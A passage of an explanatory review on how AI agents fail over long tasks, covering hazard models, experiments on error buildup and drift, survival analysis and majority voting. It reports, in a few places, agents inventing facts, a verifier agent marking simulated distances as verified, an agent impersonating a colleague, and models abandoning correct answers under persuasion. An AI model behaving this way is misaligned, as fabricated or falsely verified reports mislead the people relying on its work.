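Pr(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

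Plotted against log₂ of task length, the two-run curve is the one-run curve shifted left by 1/k. The formula does not depend on the distribution of frailty, so it can be used without knowing how many tasks are hard or how hard they are.

The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a log-logistic slope of 0.8. All three rows have the same horizon curve.

| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds at 60 minutes | Two runs both succeed at 60 minutes | Length at which both succeed half the time |
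|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 25 minutes |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 30 minutes |
| Rises (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 42 minutes |

The two runs agree more often when the hazard rises during a task, because all three rows have to produce the same curve. If the hazard rises steeply inside each task, the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty to flatten the pooled curve to a slope of 0.8, and large differences in difficulty make repeated runs agree more often. In the limit, where the agent solves each task either always or never, the two-run and one-run curves coincide.

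The size of the shift between the two curves indicates whether the hazard rises or falls with task length, even without assuming a Weibull shape. If the average hazard never rises with length, the curves must be at least one doubling apart everywhere, so a smaller gap is evidence that the hazard rises over at least part of the range. Zhao applies the same logic to a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the smaller factor implies a k of about 1.6.

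This method assumes that, given the task, runs succeed or fail independently of one another. If an evaluator launches eight runs together and a server fails, all eight may fail for a reason unrelated to the task. The outcomes then agree more than the task's difficulty alone would explain, which inflates the estimate of k and can make the hazard appear to rise.

### When a longer task is harder from the start

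A second problem is that the same success rates can come from a rising or a constant hazard, even if every run is independent. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks with 24 steps and 60% of tasks with 48. The agent may get through the first 24 steps of a long task 90% of the time, just as in a short task, and then through the next 24 only 67% of the time, so the hazard rises during the task. The longer tasks may instead be harder from their first step, with the agent getting through each half 77% of the time at a constant hazard. Both explanations give 60%, and only a record of which runs were still correct at step 24 could distinguish them.

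Interpreting k as a property of the task's hazard therefore requires the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps when they are the whole task. METR's data can't confirm this, because each task has only one length. Zhao proves that if an agent's chance of finishing never rises with task length, some model that satisfies the prefix assumption will fit the end-of-task results exactly. That model is a single falling survival curve drawn through the success rates at the different lengths, which every task is assumed to follow. If the assumption is false, no statistical method can detect the error from these results, because the false model predicts exactly the same results as the true one.

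End-of-task results can contradict the assumption in a few cases. The clearest is a higher success rate on longer tasks, since under the assumption, finishing a long task includes finishing a short one. Repeated runs can reveal another case. For example, an agent might always solve half of the 24-step tasks and never solve the rest, but have a 50% chance on every 48-step task. The success rates are equal, but two runs on the same task would both succeed 50% of the time at 24 steps and 25% of the time at 48, which no model that obeys the assumption could produce. In practice, the most likely violation is that longer tasks have harder beginnings. End-of-task results usually don't reveal this, because it only makes success fall faster with length.

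Hamilton (2026) had already pointed to "the strong correlation of task difficulty and length". An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao discusses, shows that if difficulty grows as a power of task length, the fitted shape is the within-task shape k plus the exponent. A constant hazard (k = 1) with difficulty growing as the square root of length would therefore look like a rising hazard with k = 1.5. After correcting METR's data for frailty, the paper reports shapes above 1, but it acknowledges that such data can't show whether difficulty depends on length.

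### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption on a task in which a program can check every step. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the current value by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second. For example, if the current value is 3 and the next numbers are 2 and 1, it should get 7. Every correct value is a single digit. A 48-step task begins with the same 24 steps as its 24-step version, and a run is correct at step 24 only if every value up to that point is correct.

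Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, attempted 100 such tasks in the pilot, eight times at each length. The first 24 steps were correct in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. The difference is 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 20.1). The model did worse in the longer version on 65 tasks, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

The significance test relies on the pairing. If length had no effect, the difference between the two versions of a task would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Zhao flipped the signs of the 100 differences at random 20,000 times to see how often chance would produce an average as large as the real one. For the pilot, the p-value was below 0.0001.

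Two further experiments on Qwen3-8B used new sets of 100 tasks. In the first, the gap was 14.0 points with the pilot's sampling settings and 12.8 points with the settings the model's developers recommend. In the second, it was 9.5 points. A fourth experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Zhao doubled the task lengths to 48 and 96 steps because the model was so accurate on the short versions. Its success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps, and it did worse on those first 48 steps in 85 of the 100 tasks.

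In the longer tasks here, the model has to read longer lists and produce more values. Zhao separated the two by giving models the long lists but asking for only the first half of the values. This required adding a sentence to the instructions, so Zhao also measured that sentence's effect.

| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the input | 11.5 | 16.9 |
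| More values requested, without the added sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Added sentence alone | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the effect comes from the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens (words or word fragments) to the prompt. Models normally handle prompts many times that size. The longer lists also led the model to write 1.42 times as much, so it may have had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or keeping track of a longer chain of reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists account for about half of the gap. Some of the rest came from the 69 runs, out of 800 at 96 steps, that gave no readable answer and that Zhao counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the gap would still be at least 22.8 points.

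Step-by-step records show that Qwen3-8B had a different hazard over the same steps depending on what came after them. With the recommended settings, its success rate at step 6 was the same in the 24-step and 48-step versions of the task, and at step 18 it differed by only 2 points. Among runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed in the next six steps of the 24-step version, against 13.4% in the 48-step version. The 1.8% figure is not very stable, since a fresh set of tasks under the same conditions gave 5.4%.

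The hazard also rose during at least some of the 48-step tasks. If it had been constant or falling, the share of runs that finished all 48 steps would have been at least as high as the chance that two runs of the same task both got through the first 24. In the pilot, that share was 49.5 percentage points lower. This comparison uses only tasks of one length, so it does not depend on the prefix assumption. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed the second half as a new task, the model's failure rate dropped to the level of a short task. Splitting up long work might therefore help, but only if somebody can verify the intermediate result.

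Zhao also used the true step-by-step record to check how far end-of-task data would mislead. In one experiment, a standard frailty method gave a k of 7.45 when given only whether each task ended correctly, and 4.20 when given the steps inside the runs. The method tends to overestimate k on end-of-task data even when the prefix assumption holds. But the confidence interval from end-of-task data lay wholly above the one from step data in all five of Zhao's comparisons, and in only one of 240 simulations that obeyed the assumption.

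It is unclear whether these findings apply to agents, because the experiments used two fairly small models and one kind of arithmetic puzzle, with no tools and no changing environment. The effect does not seem to require steps that depend on each other. When Zhao replaced the chain with separate sums that did not use earlier answers, success was almost perfect on short lists but still dropped by 3.6 points when the list was twice as long. Zhao fixed the main analyses before collecting the data but did not file the plans with an outside registry, so the only evidence for that order is Zhao's own records.

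In software work, a bug that takes an engineer a day to fix may be in a larger codebase than one that takes ten minutes, and the agent has to work with that larger codebase from the first minute. Nobody has measured how often METR's longer tasks begin with more material or harder steps.

### METR's runs, reanalysed in pairs

Zhao also applied the two-run method to METR's published runs, using an older release with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so their results are only partly independent evidence when they agree. The estimates assume that runs are independent given the task, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and that the horizon curve is log-logistic. Interpreting them as hazards within a task also requires the prefix assumption.

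The analysis found no evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao made 626 estimates of k, covering each model under many choices of tasks and weights, and none had a confidence interval entirely below 1. Most of these estimates reuse the same runs, so they amount to far fewer than 626 separate tests. Some of the intervals are also wide, so the analysis could have missed a falling hazard.

There was some evidence of a rising hazard for frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the newer release, the estimate of k was 2.2 for GPT-5 (interval 1.3 to 3.8) and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 (interval 1.1 to 3.4). The table gives the number of frontier models whose whole interval lay above 1.

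| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

Comparing runs from different batches avoids counting agreement caused by a shared server problem or anything else specific to one launch. Runs from the same batch agreed no more than runs from different batches, but in Zhao's simulations this comparison usually missed a modest correlation. The extra correlation between runs would have to be between 0.26 and 0.65, depending on the model, to fully explain the rising hazards in the newer release.

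The third row shows the most serious weakness. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed completing. Some of that change could come from the wider intervals that a smaller set of tasks gives. But the median estimate of k across all models also dropped, from about 1.5 for the combined data to 1.3 for the timed tasks, and it was almost exactly 1 for tasks with estimated times. The medians cover slightly different sets of models, but the higher k for the combined data than for either part suggests that some of the apparent rise in hazard comes from putting two kinds of task on one curve.

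Tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones are unevenly spread along the curve. The statistician who replied to Moss recalled that only about five of METR's 30 longest tasks had measured times. He had also heard that, for tasks with both, only around 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If tasks with estimated times are harder or easier than the estimates imply, the error will be concentrated among the longest tasks.

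Errors in human times can bias k in either direction. Purely random errors add noise to the horizontal axis and make k look too low, so correcting for them would strengthen the case for a rising hazard. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, which only METR has the data to check. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which would compress the long end of the axis, bring the two curves closer together and make k look too high.

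Every row of the table depends on the prefix assumption. In Zhao's experiments, the assumption failed in a way that makes end-of-task data overstate k. Estimates of k above 1 for frontier models may therefore mean that risk builds up during a task, or that tasks rated as longer are harder per minute from the start. Hamilton's fitted shape values below 1 don't rule out either explanation.

### Recording what happens along the way

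A benchmark could separate these explanations by recording whether each run is still correct at a preset checkpoint, using tasks of different lengths that begin the same way. The strongest design gives an agent a short and a long version of the same task, as Zhao did. A weaker design, in which each task appears at only one length, can also work. When Zhao dropped the pairing and kept half of the 100 tasks at each length, the difference was still statistically significant in all 200 random splits for one experiment and in 76% of them for another.

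Zhao cites a compatible proposal in a preprint by Mahendrakar, who argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. He recommends that evaluators publish the distribution of success rates across tasks and build realistic tasks of controlled lengths. According to the preprint's title, the choice between the accounts barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability.

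Agent tasks are harder to cut at a fixed point than a list of sums. A Princeton University study found that agents choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but vary the order, so "correct after ten actions" might mean something different each time. A workable checkpoint would be a state that every solution has to reach. For example, an agent might first have to build a database that passes its own tests, and only some runs would then go on to build a website on top of it. All the agents would need to see the full assignment at the start, as they would in real use, because a longer assignment may itself make the early steps harder.

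METR already has repeated runs, typically eight per model and task according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), so most of the extra work would be in designing longer tasks that share a beginning with shorter ones.

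## How one error changes the risk of the next

Language models are autoregressive, meaning they choose each token based on the ones before it. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this design makes them bound to fail on long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the usual form of his argument, in which each token has a probability e of being wrong, so a sequence of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per 1,000 tokens, a 5,000-token answer would be entirely correct 0.7% of the time.

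*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model completes tasks of ln s / ln p steps with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate about doubles the length of task a model can complete, even though its score on a single-step benchmark would rise only from, say, 99% to 99.5%.

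Both conclusions assume that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) defends it by arguing that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". An ordinary model cannot delete a token it has already produced, but it can write that the last line was wrong and continue from the right value. An agent can also run a test, see it fail and repair the file. The task then takes a few extra steps instead of failing.

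Independence is also doubtful, because a model reads its own earlier output at every step. This could help it notice mistakes, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a sequence. But it could also lead to more errors, because in basic training a model continues text that people wrote, while in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) tests for its effects by comparing total error with sequence length. With an average error of ε per step and no accumulation, the total over l steps would be lε. In the language generation the paper examined, the total grew faster than that.

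### A hazard that depends on the run so far

The hazard in the earlier sections is an average over all the runs that have survived to a given step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish it from the hazard of a particular run, which may depend on everything that has happened in that run:

λₜ(H) = Pr(first failure at step t | no failure before t, and history H)

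Suppose that 90% of the runs still going at step 50 contain no uncorrected error and have a 1% chance of failing at the next step. The other 10% contain one and have a 20% chance. The average hazard is then 2.9%. That average is enough to calculate how many runs will finish, but someone deciding which run to stop needs each run's hazard given its history.

A run that has gone wrong once is usually more likely to go wrong again, but the first error may not be what raised the risk. The task may have been hard from the start, making both errors more likely. This is the frailty problem within a single run. The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to introduce errors deliberately and see whether more errors follow.

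### Planting errors in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

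They tested seven open models from Alibaba and Google, at first without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Zhao found that length can also make a task harder from its first steps. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when the history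 contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length but not the effect of errors. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, for example, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

This evidence is causal because the experimenters chose which histories contained errors. It shows the effect of a history with a given share of errors, which may differ from the effect of a single mistake.

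By contrast, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The training may reward success at the task over continuing the pattern in the text, or the models may benefit because the software removes their old reasoning from the context, so they approach each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. Gemma 3 models that were only asked to think step by step still became less accurate after a history with errors.

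Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so this kind of self-conditioning may affect them less. But an agent also leaves mistakes in files, notes and messages, which remain after the software discards the agent's reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling models to recheck their previous total at each turn gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the long checks then filled their context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This suits the task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but a coding agent may need a decision it made hours earlier.

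Some weaker evidence suggests that the effect occurs in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues went through published annotations of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of household tasks. Nobody manipulated the errors in these runs, so an agent that repeated a mistake may simply never have known how to do the task.

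### One unusual tool call after another

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for a similar effect in existing records of agents working on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in ordinary software such as Gmail and Notion. Each of 22 models attempted every task three times. All three runs failed in 65% of the model-task pairs and succeeded in 12.5%. Lee concentrated on the remaining 22.5%, where the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. Neither the model's general ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference between those runs.

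Lee counted a tool call as unusual if the tool appeared in half or fewer of the successful runs of the same task by models from other families. After an unusual call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 25.2), against a baseline rate of 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and compares each run with its own average, so it does not merely reflect some runs having more unusual calls than others.

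Lee describes this as self-reinforcing drift and presents the overall finding as causal. Wang and colleagues also accept the comparison as support for a causal claim. The comparison deserves less weight than the planted errors. An agent that decides to solve a problem with a spreadsheet will open it, read it and write to it, so one decision can produce several unusual calls in a row without any of them causing the next. Unusual calls are also not necessarily mistakes. The clustering was almost as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points). Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could lead both to more usual tool choices and to success.

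Successful and failed runs used similar tools for a long time. Lee measured the overlap between the tools in a run and the usual set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Halfway through, successful runs scored 0.012 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and by the end they scored 0.039 higher. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually and that no single early mistake decides the outcome. However, this measure would miss an early mistake that leaves the choice of tools unchanged, such as a search for the wrong person in the right address book.

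If agents do drift, restarting the worst runs should help. Lee estimates that if, three-quarters of the way through, the third of runs that stray furthest from the usual tools were restarted, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried this, and the calculation assumes that a restarted run would use the usual tools as much as successful runs do. Without that advantage, a fresh run would succeed about 49% of the time, the average across these pairs of model and task, so roughly half of the estimated 8.8-point gain may come from having another attempt. A monitor would also need to know when a run was three-quarters finished. Lee proposes testing the idea by copying runs at that point, letting one copy continue and redirecting the other.

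Most other evidence is weaker because it also mixes tasks of different difficulty. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. A failed edit may confuse the agent, or the file may just be hard to edit. They also cite work on predicting failures, which found that early in a run, the predictors were hardly better than chance at telling which runs of the same task would fail.

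### Correct, deviated and failed

The effect of errors on a long task depends heavily on how often the agent recovers from them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is in one of three states: correct, deviated but recoverable, or permanently failed.

One of the agent runs they describe shows a deviated state. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. It could still have completed the task during most of that time, but it did nothing to correct its mistake.

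At each step in the model, a correct run has a probability q of deviating. A deviated run recovers with probability r, fails with probability b and otherwise stays deviated. A failed run stays failed. With q = 3%, b = 5% and r = 25%, a run that begins correct has a 97% chance of being correct after one step and a 3% chance of having deviated. After two steps the probabilities are:

- Correct: 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 94.84%
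- Deviated: 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 5.01%
- Failed: 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15%

Repeating the calculation for 100 steps gives the results below for different recovery rates.

| Chance of recovery per step | Not failed after 100 steps | Correct after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| 10% | 43.7% | 36.1% |
| 25% | 63.9% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 77.4% | 73.4% |

The 4.8% in the first row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, which is what the original compounding argument would give. Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 25% lifts survival from 11% to 64% with no change in how often errors occur. At that recovery rate, only one deviation in six ends in failure, because a deviated run is five times as likely to recover at each step as to fail. Halving the deviation rate with no recovery would raise survival to 31%, and a 5% recovery rate helps as much.

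In this model, the average hazard can also rise even though the hazard in each state is fixed. A correct run cannot fail at the next step, while a deviated run always has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, the deviated share of surviving runs grows towards 60%, so the average hazard climbs from zero towards 3% per step. With a 25% chance of recovery at each step, the share levels off at about 9% and the hazard at about 0.5%.

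Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The constant recovery rate is probably the model's least realistic assumption. An agent may notice a failed command at once but never question a false belief. If earlier errors make later ones more likely, as in the planted histories, recovery may also become harder the longer a run stays deviated. The model also treats the whole system as one run, so it does not describe how an error spreads from one agent to another.

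### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together, mostly on questions that required searching the web. A separate instance of Anthropic's language model Claude read each run in full and recorded where the first damaging error entered, how it spread and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the most common errors were poor decisions made with adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the final failure, but agents acted on it in only seven runs. In one case, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

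An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. No response removed the deviated state completely, though four removed part of it. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the same problem came back in another form. Claude judged that restoring a saved copy of the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

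These figures don't give a recovery rate, because Wang and colleagues included only failed runs and looked in each for the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure. This excludes errors that agents fully repaired, and the study's records contain some. People had earlier marked a decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin later than people had, and in most of those the mistake people marked was real but the agents had since corrected it. Agents may also ignore plenty of evidence in successful runs, so without a comparison group the 72% doesn't show how strongly ignored evidence predicts failure.

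It is also unclear how reliable the annotations are. Wang and colleagues had no measure of how often Claude and people agreed on the full set of records. The step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs, but many of those runs had only about nine steps, so some matches would occur by chance. The human label also marks the step that would have had to be right for the run to succeed, which is not necessarily where the error began.

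One finding, from a text search of the original records, does not depend on Claude. In 26 of 58 runs by one of the systems, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A study of how agents' errors build up should count these endings separately.

### Conversations as survival data

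Survival analysis can treat runs that end for reasons other than failure as censored. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which multiplies the shares of runs that get through each step, counting only those still under observation. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer in 10 of 100 conversations at the first turn, and 30 of the remaining users then leave. Of the 60 who continue, 6 get a wrong answer at the second turn. The estimated chance of getting through both turns is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Dividing the 16 failures by all 100 conversations would give a failure rate of 16%, and so a success rate of 84%, because it counts the 30 conversations that ended early as if they had got through the second turn.

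The method assumes that the users who leave would have faced the same risk as those who stay. If users leave because the answers are getting worse, the curve will be too high. Crashes caused by a content filter create the same problem if they tend to happen in runs that are already going badly.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of a game based on the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the game, or wait. If it waited through all 20 steps, it received two. Taking the marshmallow early counted as a failure, and runs without a failure were censored.

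The pooled results show a high early risk. About 6% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step, and about 18% did so by the end, which implies an average hazard of only 0.7% per step after the first. But this pattern combines models that behave differently. Bogdanov and colleagues identify three shapes:

- Nearly flat, with a low risk throughout, as in GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.
- An early spike followed by a low risk, as in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
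- Two peaks, one early and one late, as in Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

A five-step test could miss the late peak. All eight models in the study are at least a year old, so the shapes are more useful as a warning about short tests than as a guide to current products.

To measure what affects the risk, Bogdanov and colleagues used a discrete-time hazard model. The data contain one row for each step of each run, up to and including the step where the agent fails. A logistic regression then predicts failure in each row:

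ln(hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))) = αₜ + Xᵢβ

Here αₜ sets the baseline risk at each step, Xᵢ describes the model and the experimental condition, and β measures their effects. Telling the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of taking the marshmallow at a given step by 8.65. If the adult's hazard were 1%, the child's would be about 8%. Requiring the agent to question itself before acting raised the odds by 10%.

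The child's behaviour may not be a failure, since an agent that plays an impatient child convincingly is arguably doing what the prompt asked. The game also can't show whether one error leads to another, because it ends at the first error. The regression could test for this only if it included information about the run so far.

In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied conversations in which a model first answered a question correctly and then received up to eight follow-up messages designed to make it change its mind, for example by appealing to an expert or to emotion. The event was the first answer that departed from the correct one. At each turn they measured how much the meaning of the user's message differed from that of the previous message, and the total change so far.

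Abrupt changes were associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o. However, the messages came from eight templates, so an abrupt change may partly reflect a switch to a more persuasive template. Li and colleagues report that accumulated change protects a conversation, yet they also describe the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as high-risk. Those conversations had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with nearly eight for the low-risk group. Part of the apparent protection could be circular, because a conversation that survives longer has more turns in which to accumulate change.

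They then turned one of their models into an early-warning system that raised an alert when the estimated chance of failure within the next two turns was too high. They tested it on 140 conversations not used in training. It gave a warning before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and raised a false alert in 19% of the 52 that did not. A simple threshold on changes in meaning did worse, giving a warning in 62% of the conversations that failed and a false alert in 32% of those that did not.

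The warnings held up on new conversations from the same benchmark, with the same kinds of hostile message. The test was retrospective, so no alert changed what happened next. With only 52 surviving conversations, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from 11% to 32%. How often a warning is right also depends heavily on the share of conversations that fail. In this test 63% failed, and about 87% of the conversations with a warning were among them. If the same system were used on a service where 1% of conversations fail, about 4% of those it flagged would fail.

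## Redundant models and failures with a shared cause

A user can give the same work to several agents and take the majority answer, instead of trying to catch one agent's errors. Engineers call this redundancy, and use it when they fit three sensors to an aircraft and ignore the one that disagrees. It helps less when the agents fail on the same tasks, as copies of one language model often do.

### What a majority vote gains

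Suppose three agents each fail with probability p, and the vote fails when at least two of them do. If the failures are independent, exactly two agents fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. Adding these gives

P(vote fails) = 3p² − 2p³

When each agent fails 5% of the time, the vote fails 0.73% of the time, about a seventh as often. If each agent fails more than 50% of the time, voting raises the failure rate because the majority is usually wrong.

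The simplest way to drop the independence assumption is the beta factor β, the share of a component's failure probability that comes from a cause it shares with its redundant partners. With p = 5% and β = 0.2, all the agents fail together with probability c = βp = 1%. The rest of the time, each fails independently with probability q = (p − c)/(1 − c) = 4.04%, which keeps its overall failure rate at 5%. The vote then fails with probability

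c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³) = 1.47%

| Number of agents | Vote fails, independent failures | Vote fails, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.01% |

Adding more agents cannot bring the failure rate in the last column below 1%, because the shared cause makes them all fail together. With five agents, halving β would cut the rate to 0.6%.

The voting rule can also fail, for example if the software wrongly decides that two answers match. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its calculation. If the voting rule fails with probability v, and the agents' errors make the vote wrong with probability Φ when the rule works, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)Φ, which is never lower than v.

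In a small test of majority voting, three models read a chemical's official hazard statements from a saved web page. On the seven chemicals with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70, less often than Gemini or Qwen, but seven chemicals are too few to tell whether it differs from GPT-5-mini. Voting is more useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

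### Why programs written separately fail together

The formula doesn't determine the value of the beta factor, so it has to come from elsewhere. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why some dependence is almost unavoidable. They considered N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs.

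Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that such programmers might write that would fail on input x. If we pick two programs at random and hold the input fixed, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive and programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never speak to each other. The same thing happens when a user retries a language model on inputs with different failure probabilities.

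When three programs vote, the average uses 3θ² − 2θ³ instead of θ². A single program fails 5% of the time in every row of the table below.

| How failures fall across inputs | Vote of three fails | Vote of very many fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 5% of programs | 0.7% | 0% |
| One input in four defeats 20% of programs, the rest none | 2.6% | 0% |
| One input in ten defeats 50% of programs, the rest none | 5% | 5% |
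| One input in sixteen defeats 80% of programs, the rest none | 5.6% | 6.25% |

In the last row, voting makes failure more likely because the majority is usually wrong on the hard inputs. The beta-factor example also fits this model. In that example, 1% of inputs make every program fail, and each of the other inputs makes 4.04% of programs fail.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied that the programs need not all come from the same kind of programmer using the same method. A manager could force diversity by requiring different languages or techniques. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out the result for two methods A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

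P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of all inputs involve geometry. Each program written by method A fails on a random 10% of those inputs and on no others, and each program written by method B fails on a random 10% of the remaining inputs and on no others. Every program then fails 5% of the time, so if failures were independent, any two programs would fail together 0.25% of the time. Instead, two A programs fail together 0.5% of the time, and an A program and a B program never do.

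Forced diversity can therefore do better than independence, although Popov and Littlewood think the covariance will probably not be negative in practice. They also warn that some kinds of testing make programs more alike. If engineers run two versions side by side and fix the faults that make their outputs differ, each version improves, but the remaining faults are the ones both versions share.

### Student programmers and coding agents

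The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

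The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of those two cases. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Programs from one university also shared failures with programs from the other, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming independence may overstate how reliable voting is, not that voting is useless.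 They limited even that conclusion to the program they had studied.

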